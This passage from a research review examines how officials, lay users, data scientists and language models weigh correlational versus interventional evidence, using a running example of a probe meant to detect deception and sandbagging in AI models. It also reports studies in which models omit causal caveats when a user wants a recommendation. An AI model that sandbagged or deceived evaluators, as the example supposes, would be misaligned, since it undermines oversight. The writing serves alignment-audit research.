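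Officials who weren't told that the study was a randomized trial may have assumed it was, in which case the label added no information. The label also came without an explanation, and someone who doesn't know why randomization matters has no reason to trust a randomized study more. Sample size is much easier to appreciate, but people can give it too much weight, since a large sample reduces chance error without removing bias from a common cause.

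In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked 172 government officials and staff of aid organizations to choose between programs intended to raise school enrollment. The aid staff preferred programs backed by experiments to programs backed by observational studies, and would accept an effect 5.8 percentage points smaller to get experimental evidence. The officials would accept an effect 3.8 points smaller, but this result was not statistically significant.

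The results don't show that aid staff care about design and officials don't. *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (Vivalt, 2025) presents later figures from the same project, in which the estimate is 5.3 points for officials and 4.7 for aid staff. The officials' estimate is still not significant because their answers varied more, and the data are compatible with anything from no preference to a very strong one. The firmest evidence that officials are indifferent to design therefore comes from the large US samples.

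Reading an experiment is also different from commissioning one. *Randomized Controlled Trial Aversion among Public Sector Leadership* (Cardon and Lopoo, 2024) found that most of 2,050 government and nonprofit leaders did not choose a randomized trial when they had to pick how to evaluate a program. They were especially reluctant when the program was more intensive, perhaps because they thought the control group would miss out. That reason doesn't apply to an ablation experiment, because nobody goes without a service.

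### Good news and uncertain news

How officials handle uncertainty also matters, because a safety report may give a causal result with a wide margin of error or a correlation with a narrow one. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested this with 400 people recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a program, saw hypothetical results, and then revised those probabilities. This let Vivalt and Coville compare each revision with the one Bayes' rule requires.

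Before seeing any results, officials expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programs. Participants overall then revised their estimates more when results were better than they had expected than when results were worse. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of confidence intervals, although this was statistically significant in only one of three main tests. Vivalt and Coville estimate that a typical participant who read six studies would end up expecting an effect of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 under Bayes' rule. The participant's 95% interval for the effect would be 2.2 points wide, compared with 3.2 under Bayes' rule.

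Participants gave uncertainty some weight in another part of the experiment. They divided real money among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. A larger estimated effect raised the share for cash transfers by 7.1 percentage points, and a wide confidence interval lowered it by 8.4. People who saw a wide interval also gave more to research.

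Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between officials and researchers. With so few officials, they could have missed a moderate difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that researchers are immune. They also found that participants responded more appropriately to sample sizes than to confidence intervals expressing the same precision. That is a reason to tell officials that the probe result comes from 200 runs, rather than give them only an interval.

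It is hard to predict which AI safety findings an official will welcome. One who hopes to approve a model may welcome a report that a probe found no sign of deception, while one who already favors strict rules may welcome a report that it found some. A causal explanation might influence either official more when it supports what they hoped to hear. In Scurich and Shniderman's experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty similarly judged the same brain research differently.

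### Explaining and teaching methods

Officials may pay more attention to a method when somebody explains it. In a second experiment with the same 2,079 people, Nakajima asked them to predict how much charter schools in one city raised math scores. On average they predicted almost no effect, 0.03 standard deviations. She then told one group that researchers put the effect at 0.25 standard deviations. A second group got the same estimate with a short, plain explanation of how the researchers reached it. A third group saw a forecast by other officials, and a fourth saw nothing.

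Nakajima describes each revised belief as a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × information received

A weight *w* of 0 means that the official ignored the information, and a weight of 1 means that the official adopted it completely. She measured the weights immediately and again six weeks later:

| Information | Weight at once | Weight after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' estimate alone | 35.5% | 7.2% |
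| The same estimate with an explanation | 34.3% | 20.2% |

An official who started at 0.03 would therefore move to about 0.11 at first in either group. Six weeks later, the official would be at about 0.05 without the explanation and 0.07 with it. The explanation did not increase the estimate's initial influence, but more of that influence lasted. Nakajima thinks the initial response to the bare number was mostly spurious, since people may repeat a figure they have just seen without coming to believe it.

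In this comparison, the finding stayed the same and only the officials' knowledge of the research design changed. The explanation described how researchers knew that charter schools raised scores, and did not add a mechanism for how the schools do it. When Nakajima asked what had informed their views on charter schools, 34.6% of the officials who had read the explanation mentioned research, compared with 18% of those who had received no information. But the explanation did not significantly change the priority officials gave charter schools in their recommendations to their own agencies.

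More thorough teaching has had larger effects. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) worked with about 200 people entering Pakistan's elite civil service. The paper calls them deputy ministers, while the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* calls them civil servants. A lottery assigned each person either *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to telling causes from correlations, or a self-help book. They wrote two graded essays on their book, watched a lecture by one of its authors and discussed it in a workshop.

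Six months after receiving the books, the policymakers said how much they would pay for different kinds of evidence on whether deworming children raises their earnings as adults. Those who had studied econometrics would pay 50% more of their own money for a randomized trial than the others would, and about 300% more from public funds. For correlational data, they would pay 50% less of their own money than the others and 33% less public money. Studying econometrics did not change what they would pay for a senior official's advice, so it did not simply make them value all information more.

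All of them then read that a randomized trial had found that deworming raised hourly earnings by 13%. Those trained in econometrics moved their estimates toward 13%, while the others on average did not. The share of trained officials who chose a deworming program over school computer labs rose from 40% to 80%. The increase came only from those who had expected an effect below 13%, as expected if the trial result caused it. The researchers had recommended the computer labs to everyone beforehand, so officials who wanted to please them would have chosen the labs.

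This is the best evidence that officials can learn to treat causal and correlational evidence differently, but it has two gaps. Everyone read about a trial, so the experiment doesn't show whether trained officials would have resisted a correlation that pointed the same way. It also can't show whether the training led them to discount correlations too much. A correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment but still has some value, as when the probe's alarm raised the probability of deception from 10% to 31%. An official who has learned only the slogan "correlation is not causation" might leave the probability at 10%.

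### A test still under way

*Do Policymakers Distinguish Correlation from Causation?* (Keeble, 2026) is a more direct test that began in June 2026. It is a registered survey of up to 250 policymakers in several countries, who read short summaries of evidence that text-message reminders help hospitals discharge patients faster. The evidence is either a correlation or the result of random assignment, and it comes from either the policymaker's own country or a similar foreign one.

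Participants rate from 1 to 7 how convincing the evidence is that the reminders "led to" faster discharges, and say how willing they would be to rely on it. The other experiments lack a question like the first, which asks about cause directly and separately from the decision. If officials rate the two kinds of evidence differently but would act on both, the indifference the People Lab found reflects priorities rather than confusion.

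Everyone eventually reads all four versions, which makes the point of the study fairly obvious, so Keeble's main analysis uses only the first summary each person sees. With 250 participants, this analysis could reliably detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation but might miss a smaller one. Keeble registered the study three weeks after it began, and the analysis plan is not public. The project is due to end in March 2027, and no results appear to be available yet. Like the earlier experiments, it changes the design. Bazzoli et al. (2025) have registered another choice experiment, *Policymaker Preferences for Study Characteristics in Evidence-Based Policy*, on how policymakers value different study designs.

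### Officials reading AI safety reports

One large experiment on officials did involve AI, but it compared stories with expert information. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes how Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained a narrative, some contained expert information, and some only described the organization. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that the narratives were as persuasive as the expert information. A story about AI's effects on people usually implies causes, but it also has characters and consequences, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the causal content. It does suggest that stories can be persuasive even on technical subjects.

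The other experiments support the narrower prediction that many officials without research training would give a probe correlation and an ablation experiment similar weight if both reported equally striking numbers. It is less clear whether the word "drives" would affect their judgment. Officials who assume that every reported difference is causal would draw the same conclusion from either write-up of the 200 runs, but those who skip the methods and rely on the summary might be strongly affected by a causal verb, because they would not learn that nobody had intervened. Both kinds of official could appear indifferent to study design. Giving officials a causal story and data that contradict it, as Charles and Kendall did with lay people, would help to distinguish the two kinds, but none of these experiments did so.

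The form of the numbers may be a more immediate concern. The probe fired in 60% of the runs with underperformance and 20% of the others. A developer could accurately write that it fired 40 percentage points more often or 200% more often. If the People Lab's result carries over, the second version would impress officials more, even in a report with no causal language. A researcher comparing causal and statistical write-ups would have to use the same form for the figures in both, or the format could account for the whole difference in how officials respond.

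Officials also need causal evidence for some decisions about AI more than for others. A housing program is worth copying only if it caused the fall in evictions, so ignoring a study's method is a serious mistake. But delaying a model's release is a precaution, and a probe that predicts deception can justify it even if the signal it reads does nothing to cause the deception. If the developer proposes to make the model safe by removing that signal, officials need evidence that the signal is a cause. An official who accepted the correlation as a reason for delay could easily accept it here too.

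Local officials could also draw on their own knowledge of politics, budgets and tenants, and they gave some of those considerations more weight than the evaluation method. Few officials have similar experience with language models, so they might study the methods more closely, or they might defer to an adviser. Vivalt and colleagues found some sign of deference even on familiar subjects, since officials would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the program. An official may read only an adviser's one-line summary, in which case the adviser's choice of verb matters more than the developer's.

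Nakajima's explanation suggests that whoever writes that summary could take the simple precaution of saying what the developer did. "We removed the signal in 100 runs, and the scores recovered" is only slightly longer than "a deception circuit drives the underperformance". For the original 200 runs, the writer would say that the developer recorded the probe's readings and changed nothing. Officials might react to both reports in the same way at first, but her results suggest that they would remember more of the evidence weeks later, when many of them would be making the decision.

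## Studies of people reading explanations of AI models

Some software lets people with no technical training see a model's internal signals directly, and some lets them change those signals and watch what happens. Researchers who test such software may measure satisfaction (how helpful people found it), trust (whether they would rely on the model), and accuracy (whether they can now predict the model or make better decisions). These outcomes don't always improve together. For example, irrelevant neuroscience can make an explanation more satisfying without making it any better.

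### A chart of a chatbot's personality

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 American adults to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each participant wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave, and then had ten minutes to talk with the chatbot. Before the conversation, 42 of them saw a circular chart of the chatbot's personality traits, inferred from the model's activations. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

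The chart works much like a deception probe. For each of eight traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), Karny and colleagues told a small language model to show the trait in some replies and its opposite in others, then scored each system prompt along the resulting direction. As a check, another model wrote prompts that asked for each trait at five strengths. The requested strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the traits, but only 34% for hallucination (making things up). This evidence is correlational because the researchers did not test the directions by steering the model.

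Participants predicted their chatbot's traits before they saw the chart. Their predictions correlated positively with the scores (0.68 for empathy), but on average were significantly too high or too low for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and serious.

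Karny and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably anticipate a chatbot's behavior from its prompt. That may be too strong, because they compared the predictions with internal scores rather than with what the chatbots wrote. The scales for the predictions and the internal scores also match only loosely. The researchers' highest-scoring test prompt set the top of the internal scale for each trait, and shorter prompts got more extreme scores for the same content. Someone who wrote a long, warm prompt could therefore correctly expect a warm chatbot and still appear to have overestimated its empathy.

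After the conversations, the two groups compared as follows:

| Average | With the chart | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 |
| Feeling of having made the chatbot they wanted (1 to 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 |
| Versions of the system prompt | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they were no more confident than the others that they could predict unintended behavior, and their chatbots ended up with much the same personality as the others'. Nobody repeated the trait predictions after seeing the chart, so the study can't show whether the chart made anyone's predictions more accurate.

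Karny and colleagues suggest that the chart reassured people by letting them see measurements of how their prompt affected the model, even though it didn't help them foresee problems. No prompt activated the toxicity direction, so the chart may also have reassured people by showing that the chatbot wasn't toxic, which is a reasonable basis for trusting it more.

Alternatively, the chart may have had no effect on trust. The group that saw it reported slightly more trust beforehand, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in trust afterward was the only significant one among ten questionnaire comparisons. Ten independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 40% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that people enjoy seeing inside a model than that doing so makes them trust it.

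One participant did get something like a useful warning. They had asked for an honest chatbot, noticed that honesty had little weight in the chart, and then saw the chatbot present false information.

### Changing a model's internal state by hand

The chart only displays a model's internal signals, while *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave non-experts a tool for intervening on them. A user might enter "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome". For each sentence, the tool displays a grid of words that roughly indicates the model's state at every layer and every point in the text. This technique, called the logit lens, is observational, like a probe.

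The user can then drag a cell from the Eiffel Tower grid onto the Colosseum grid, which replaces the model's state at that one point (activation patching). If the model now puts the Colosseum in Paris, the copied state was enough to change the answer in that sentence. The result doesn't show that the model stores the information only there, or that the same point matters in other sentences.

Some non-experts see for themselves that an intervention is needed. In an earlier workshop, 13 philosophy graduate students used only the logit lens, and several asked for a way to test whether the model used what the lens displayed. They noticed the difference between correlation and cause by working with the evidence. But when the researchers asked what they thought of interpretability techniques, some students said they trusted the lens because of their conversations with the workshop's leaders, not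 because of anything in its output.

The main study had 61 participants without a background in AI. Of these, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a small language model's parts fit together. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions, mostly about how language models produce text. PatchLens users got 7.4 right on average and the others 8.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

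The two groups rated their own understanding about equally, at 3.45 and 3.30 out of 5. When Lincroft and colleagues converted these ratings to the same scale as the test scores, PatchLens users' ratings exceeded their scores on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for the other group. The conversion is rough, since a rating of 3 doesn't mean 50% correct. Still, two of the largest gaps concerned whether a model's confidence means it is correct and whether a model retrieves its answers or generates them. Someone who misunderstands either point could easily misread a safety report.

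None of the nine topics covered what a patch can prove, so the study leaves open whether people who run an intervention learn how it differs from a correlation. It does suggest how people are likely to misread a null result. If a patch changes nothing, a researcher learns that the relevant information is probably elsewhere, but a beginner can't tell this from a broken tool. One participant spent a long time dragging cells and doubted ever getting it to work. An official who reads about an ablation that had no effect might similarly dismiss it as a failed experiment, when it is evidence against the proposed cause.

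PatchLens got people to experiment. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 people who used the diagram. Most adapted questions from the tutorial. For example, one user claimed to have told the model their mother's name the day before and asked for "my mother's name again", which tests whether the model knows anything beyond the current prompt.

Evidence conflicts on whether learning how a model works helps people use it. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and what its limitations are did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and led them to ignore more of its correct ones. They also cite Clerc and colleagues, who found that students judged a model's responses more accurately after a two-hour workshop.

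### Highlighted words as causes

A more common kind of explanation highlights the words or parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model's prediction. Lincroft and colleagues cite research by Schuff and colleagues in which users systematically interpreted the highlights as causes of the prediction, even where the model did not rely on the highlighted parts.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) studied how people use highlights that explain a model's predictions. Their 173 participants worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each review, participants guessed the model's prediction and then edited the text to lower the model's confidence in it. Some participants saw explanations, but only during training rounds.

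One group saw highlights from LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by making small changes to the text. When these people replaced words, the first word they replaced was among the most strongly highlighted fifth 67% of the time. They evidently treated highlighted words as likely causes of the verdict. But their edits in these rounds lowered the model's confidence by only 10.2 percentage points on average, compared with 10.7 for people without highlights. Trying the highlighted words first was sensible because participants could immediately see whether an edit worked, which someone reading the same highlights in a report can't do.

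Arora and colleagues also tested a much more useful explanation. They trained a simpler model to imitate the original one, and used it to highlight words and to list 40 words that pointed toward one verdict or the other. In the test rounds, people who had trained with this explanation lowered the original model's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for those who had trained without one. They reversed its verdict on 32% of reviews, compared with 12% for the others. But they were no better at guessing its verdict, getting 56% right compared with 57%.

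Changing a model's output is therefore a different ability from predicting it. One effective word may be enough to change the output, but predicting it requires weighing everything in the review. The reverse can also happen. Nguyen and colleagues' probe distinguished tests from real use but gave them little control over sandbagging. If a study reports only that an explanation improved "understanding", readers may not be able to tell which ability improved, and an evaluator might need the other.

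### Readers with technical training

Safety researchers know far more about models than these participants did, so data scientists are a closer comparison. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company, then surveyed 197 others with experience in the field. Participants used plots of how much each fact about a person, such as age or education, contributed to a model's prediction that the person earned over $50,000 a year.

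The researchers had planted problems in the data. For a tenth of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, so the model's predictions spiked at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious about this. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

One participant remarked that "Age 38 seems to have the highest positive influence on income" and accepted this without knowing why. The plot accurately showed how the model used age, but the participant mistook this for what affects people's income. A reader of a safety report could make a similar mistake by taking "this signal lowers the model's score" to mean "the model is trying to deceive us".

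In the survey, about half of the participants saw plots with scrambled labels, so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely than other participants to voice suspicions, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Across all versions, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favorably for deployment, although no more than 6% could accurately explain the scores on any type of plot.

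People with more experience in machine learning read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model, though Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and widely used, much as the philosophy students trusted their workshop leaders. A method's reputation can reasonably indicate whether it is generally sound, but not whether it supports a particular conclusion.

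Training in AI may also make people too impressed by some evidence. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study in which Upol Ehsan and colleagues showed three robots to people with and without a background in AI. The robots took the same actions, but one gave reasons in plain English, one only described each action, and one showed the numbers used to choose it. Both groups trusted the numbers too much. People with an AI background associated them with logical thinking, even when they couldn't fully make sense of them. Those without one thought that anything so hard to understand must be intelligent.

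The numbers were closer to the real mechanism, because the robot took whichever action had the highest number. The verbal reasons imitated what a person might say while doing the same task. The study therefore doesn't compare causal with statistical framing, but it suggests that a page of figures is not a neutral baseline. Readers can easily understand that a probe fired in 60 of 100 runs, but a table of AUROC scores might impress them for the wrong reasons.

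These studies predate today's language models, and neither tested mechanistic interpretability. Lincroft and colleagues still cited Kaur's results in 2026 as evidence that practitioners trust interpretability tools too much. They noted that almost all the evidence on how people read these tools' output comes from methods that score how important each input is. Researchers who build their own probes probably understand them better than data scientists understand an unfamiliar plot, but colleagues who read about those probes may not.

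### Whether an explanation improves decisions

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose judging an explanation by how much better people decide with it than without it. This requires specifying the possible decisions, the possible facts, how likely each fact is, and how good each decision would be given each fact.

In the earlier example, the probe fired on 80 of 100 deceptive models and 180 of 900 honest ones. Suppose that releasing an honest model is worth 1 point, releasing a deceptive one costs 4 points, and holding a model back is worth nothing. Without the probe, the best policy is to release everything:

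900 × 1 − 100 × 4 = 500 points

With the probe, the best policy is to hold back the 260 models that set it off and release the rest:

720 × 1 − 20 × 4 = 640 points

The probe is therefore worth 140 points. Perfect knowledge would bring the total to 900, so the probe provides 35% of the possible improvement.

For an ideal reader, calling the signal a "deception circuit" adds nothing to the 140 points, because the same 260 models set off the alarm whatever the signal is called. Guo and colleagues prove a related result, that an explanation derived entirely from a model's input and output can't improve the decisions of an ideal reader who already has both. Such an explanation can help only real people, who may not extract all the information from the input and output on their own.

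For the same reason, wording can change a real reader's decisions, but the cost depends on the stakes. Suppose that causal wording convinces someone that an alarm means an 80% chance of deception, when the correct figure is 31%:

| Cost of releasing a deceptive model | Hold back if the chance of deception exceeds | Total if the reader believes 31% | Total if the reader believes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
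| 4 points | 20% | 640 | 640 |
| 1.5 points | 40% | 750 | 690 |

When the penalty for releasing a deceptive model is 4 points, both readers hold back the same models, so the mistaken belief does no harm. When the penalty is 1.5 points, releasing even the models that set off the probe is correct, and the misled reader loses 60 points by holding them back.

Guo and colleagues recommend that, before running an experiment, researchers calculate the most that an ideal reader could gain from the available information and measure how much of that gain people already achieve without an explanation. If little of the gain remains, no explanation can help much. They recommend randomly assigning explanations and measuring the improvement only after these checks.

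Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which people made decisions with AI assistance. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions. In one set of experiments that they reanalyzed, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations never raised their accuracy by more than about one percentage point. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgments had missed.

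Their other reanalysis concerned fake hotel reviews, which people are bad at spotting. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words also raised it by 7. Random highlights can't have taught anyone how the model worked. Arora and colleagues report that people classify about 60% of such reviews correctly and models nearly 90%, so people may have improved because any highlighting made them more willing to follow the model. If so, the same trust in a model less accurate than they were would have made them do worse.

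Guo and colleagues also tried their method on a simple alignment audit, using a language model to simulate human reviewers. The simulated reviewers had to decide whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, based on the internal signals that contributed most to that model's output. An ideal reader could get nearly all the available benefit from the top three signals. The simulated reviewers improved by only 2 percentage points with three signals and 4 with five, so they were not using most of the information. Because no people made these decisions, the results are weak evidence about how human auditors would perform.

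## How language models treat correlation, cause and the form of evidence

A language model that already infers causes from correlations alone is unlikely to be swayed much by a causal verb, just like an official who assumes that every reported difference is causal. A model that distinguishes correlation from causation could treat the verb as extra evidence, rightly or wrongly. It therefore helps to know how models handle correlation and causation before asking them to judge an alignment finding.

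### Causes inferred from bare data

Psychologists study illusory causes with the contingency task. Participants see a series of patients, learn who took a pill and who recovered, and then rate how well the pill works. If 40% of patients recover with the pill and 40% without it, there is no evidence that the pill does anything, so participants should rate it at zero.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave this task to three models. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients whose recovery rate was the same with and without a treatment. The models played a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 meaning "quite effective".

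| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings at zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Zero is a strict standard, because a careful doctor might not rule out a benefit. If ten patients took the pill and ten didn't, equal recovery rates of 40% are compatible with a true difference of about 40 percentage points in either direction. But this uncertainty also allows for harm, and it can't justify an average rating of 76. Prior knowledge doesn't explain the ratings either, because the models rated invented treatments such as "Glimber medicine" no lower than real drugs such as paracetamol for fever.

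Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may simply avoid the ends of a rating scale. Their study had no human participants, and human versions of the task usually show patients one at a time, so the ratings don't show whether these models did worse than people. All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published the same test on current ones.

The same three models had already presented correlations as causal in an earlier writing task. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024) tested them by requesting news headlines about 100 spurious correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and US patents. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote causal headlines for 34% of them and GPT-4o-Mini for 35%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was lower, close to the 22% that an earlier study had found in press releases written by people. All three wrote causal headlines more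 often when the user described the relationship as causal, even though the abstracts they were given were still correlational. They may have been following the request rather than believing the causal claim, since the user had asked for a catchy headline about a causal discovery.

Newer language models are not reliably more cautious than older ones about inferring a connection from inconclusive evidence. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with 100 people on two stories in which a connection was possible but unproven. One was about a surge of emails before a promotion decision, and the other was about business owners who raised their prices after a visit. The models and people rated how strongly the events were connected from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the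 older GPT-3.5 averaged 4.44, while GPT-5 averaged 5.54 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24.

The models did respond to evidence. GPT-5.2's average rating fell to 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection, and rose to 6.98 when records directly confirmed one. Asking models to reason step by step reduced the average amount by which their ratings exceeded the human rating from about 24% to 11%. No single rating of the original stories is correct, because suspicious timing is some evidence of a connection, but the models gave higher ratings than people did on the same facts. The automated analyst in the sandbagging game drew a similarly strong conclusion when it attributed an accuracy of 49.9% to deliberate failure.

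In another task by Mai and colleagues, participants read 26 statements about one animal community and 13 about another, then chose a teammate from one of them. The share of good behavior was the same in both. People chose the less-described community 46% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 12% of the time. Mai and colleagues treat any rate below 50% as an illusion. This is questionable because, under Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, the expected share of good behavior is 67.9% for the community with 26 statements and 66.7% for the one with 13, so someone who always acts on a slight advantage would never choose the less-described community.

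GPT-5.2's choices in a follow-up are harder to justify. The larger group had a lower share of good behavior (16 of 24 statements, against 9 of 13), so the smaller group was the better choice by the same calculation. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller group only 31% of the time. The difference in quality was tiny, but the result suggests that an LLM judge could favor a long list of findings over a short list with a slightly better record.

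### Causes that the prompt states

Models appear to reason much better when they are told what causes what. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 university students on problems in which two independent causes can each produce the same effect. Suppose deception and an odd question format can each lower a model's score. A low score raises the probability of both. If an evaluator then learns that the format was odd, the probability of deception should fall again because the format already accounts for the score, an inference called explaining away.

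The students explained away too little. When they learned that one cause was present, they lowered their estimate for the other by only about 10 percentage points, while most models lowered it far more. Unlike most models, people also tended to treat one cause as a sign of the other before they knew anything about the effect, although they had read that the causes were independent. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

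However, most models also relied more heavily than people on the causes stated in the prompt. People allowed for unmentioned causes, while models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the stated ones as almost the only ones. The problems gave no base rates or causal strengths, so neither approach was numerically correct. Keeping to the stated causes is appropriate in a textbook problem but could be a weakness in a safety report, because an unmentioned common cause is often what makes a correlation misleading. A model that reads "a deception circuit drives the underperformance" might reason correctly from that premise without considering whether it had been tested. Dettki and colleagues presented the causal links as given, so their experiment can't show how readily models would treat a link as uncertain.

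### Warnings that depend on the request

A user's request can strongly affect whether a model mentions an alternative explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* gave four models the same statistics with two different requests. Its six scenarios concerned companies that had adopted AI. In one, adopters' labor costs were 15% lower on average, but adopters might also have differed from other firms in size or industry. In another, adopters held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted AI because they already wanted fewer meetings.

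In one request, the user asked the model to examine the data academically, from the perspective of causal relationships. In the other, the user asked for advice on a management decision, in a form they could present at a meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named at least one specific problem, such as a common cause or reversed causation. In a separate run, the user replied to the management advice with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

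| Model | Cautious when asked academically | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after being asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The models could evidently identify the problems, since one sentence that named none of them brought the warnings back. But the measure covers what a response mentions, not how confident the model is that the relationship is causal. A model might leave out a warning because the user asked for something else.

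The academic request and the request to reconsider both explicitly mention causal relationships, but the management request doesn't, so the study can't fully separate the effect of a business context from the effect of not asking about causes. In one scenario, the management version asked "How should we judge this?" without presupposing a course of action, and three of the models were cautious in all ten of their responses. In the five scenarios that asked for help with a recommendation or its justification, only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. This difference suggests that pressure to support an action matters more than the business setting, but it rests on a single scenario, which the study set apart only after the results were known.

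Claude Opus 4.7 scored every response, including its own. The author checked 50 of Opus's management responses by hand and agreed with 90% of the scores, but did not check the other models' responses. Even so, modest scoring errors cannot explain a drop of more than 80 percentage points in all four models.

An official who asks a model to turn the 200 probe runs into a recommendation on release should therefore not expect it to mention common causes unprompted. Nearly a third of abstracts of observational studies make causal claims, which suggests that people omit such warnings too. With a model, the official can ask about common causes in a one-sentence follow-up.

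### Observations that drown out interventions

When evidence from an intervention conflicts with a correlation, a careful reader gives priority to the intervention. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested whether models learn to do this, using artificial worlds. In these worlds, raising one quantity raises another, but a hidden common cause makes the two negatively correlated. Similarly, a good drug can look harmful if sicker patients are more likely to take it.

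Xun trained small models from scratch on numerical records from such worlds. Some records only observed the quantities, while others reported what happened when an experimenter set one of them. The models then had to predict the effect of a new intervention in each of 50 worlds:

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
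| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Given records of both observations and interventions, the model often followed the misleading correlation. Doubling the number of interventions didn't help, but deleting the observations did, so the model had learned to use interventions, and the observations interfered with this.

This experiment varied the design behind the evidence, not its wording. The models used a vocabulary of 41 symbols and never read a sentence about causes, so the result is not evidence that causal verbs change a model's conclusions. Most of the tests used a model with 25.7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is very small by current standards. A version with 0.93 billion parameters still got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 worlds with mixed records, compared with 3 of 50 with interventions alone.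 These results can't establish whether a current model would let a striking correlation outweigh a contrary ablation in the same report, but the question is worth testing.

### The same counts in two forms

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a test of reworded evidence, though it doesn't involve causes. It gave models the results of coin tosses either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary of the counts. Both contain everything relevant to the coin's bias, so an ideal reader would treat them the same.

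The researchers looked beyond the model's current estimate to how firmly it held that estimate. An ideal observer who starts with no idea of the coin's bias, and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, gives the next toss this chance of landing heads:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50%. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 60% and the second only to 51%. Li and colleagues call this resistance the weight of a belief and measure it by adding new tosses:

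weight = number of new tosses × (influence of the old evidence / influence of the new tosses)

For an ideal observer, a belief based on 64 tosses has a weight of 64 whatever form the evidence took. The researchers tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, asking either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how likely heads was on the next one. Three of the models show how widely the weights varied:

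| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

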